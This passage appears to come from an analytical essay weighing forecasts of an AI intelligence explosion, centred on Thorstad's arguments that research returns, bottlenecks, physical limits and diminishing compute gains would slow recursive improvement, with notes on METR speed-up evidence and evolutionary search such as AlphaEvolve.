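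Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months, which suggests the forecast isn't very stable. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November conversation published by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Both agreed that this gap is not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

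### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad wrote before any of these measurements were made. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but he disputed that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude beyond ours. He considered this claim so unusual that it needed very strong evidence, and he gave four reasons to expect growth to slow.

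**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. He argues that better researchers would still face this problem, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who looks for them.

Thorstad also cites computer chips. Their capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold. This example supports his case less than it seems to. Over those roughly 21 doublings, each one took only about 14% more research effort than the last. If every doubling in chip capacity had also doubled the researchers' output, as the growth model assumes for software, each doubling would have taken 0.57 times as long as the one before, which corresponds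 to an r of about 5. Better chips did not do the research, so progress did not accelerate like this, and the industry had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the pace. The drug figures look much worse for an explosion. Thorstad is right that r differs between fields and that nobody can assume a high value for AI.

**A single bottleneck can limit the whole speed-up.** If a computer can speed up nine-tenths of a job but not the rest, the whole job can never run more than ten times as fast. METR's results suggest that the bottlenecks at Anthropic allow a speed-up of nearly 2 times, but they don't show whether the limit is 3 times or 300. A limit of 10 times would rule out the explosion that Bostrom describes, but it would still allow ten years of progress in one, which might be too fast for people to predict or control.

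**Resource and physical limits will eventually slow hardware improvement.** Thorstad points to the cost of chip factories, the heat that circuits produce, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. They are weaker evidence of a limit on software running on existing chips, where the room for improvement is unknown.

**More computing power brings less than proportional gains.** Thorstad cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance rose only linearly. For the games, this depends partly on the scale. Each extra 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. METR's index is similarly ambiguous, because nobody knows how many points amount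 to twice the intelligence. Still, Thorstad's point reveals a gap in the growth model, which counts doublings of software efficiency, because a thousandfold gain in efficiency need not make a system a thousand times as intelligent, or even much better at research.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. The results from the self-editing coding agents in the previous section support this criticism, since an agent's own score was a poor predictor of how good its descendants would be.

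The evidence of 2026 makes Thorstad's demand for proof somewhat easier to meet. In 2010 Chalmers had one comparison, between Turing and an average person. Now there is a measured acceleration, and AI probably played a large part in it. But Thorstad's main objection is that growth has to remain fast over many rounds of improvement, and about a year of faster progress can't show that it will. World population also grew faster and faster for a long time before its growth slowed.

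### Where genetic algorithms fit in

Anthropic's published evidence does not indicate that genetic algorithms caused the speed-up. People use language models to write code and help with experiments, and gradient descent trains the next model. Because so much of METR's evidence is secret, outsiders cannot rule out that some evolutionary search was involved. The clearest public example of evolutionary search in such a loop is at Google, where AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That is tiny compared with a 1.7-fold speed-up, but it came from one change to one routine, so it doesn't show how much the method could do.

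An ordinary genetic algorithm repeats the same optimisation process, so it lacks the feedback that the growth model describes. If the fitness function rewards walking, the thousandth generation may walk well, but the search for the next generation works as it did at the start.

The feedback appears only when the evolved programs take over part of the research, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did using a fixed language model. If evolved networks became good enough to do AI research, they could produce this feedback without gradient descent, and the same questions about r and experiments would apply. So far, the networks that do this work have been trained by gradient descent.
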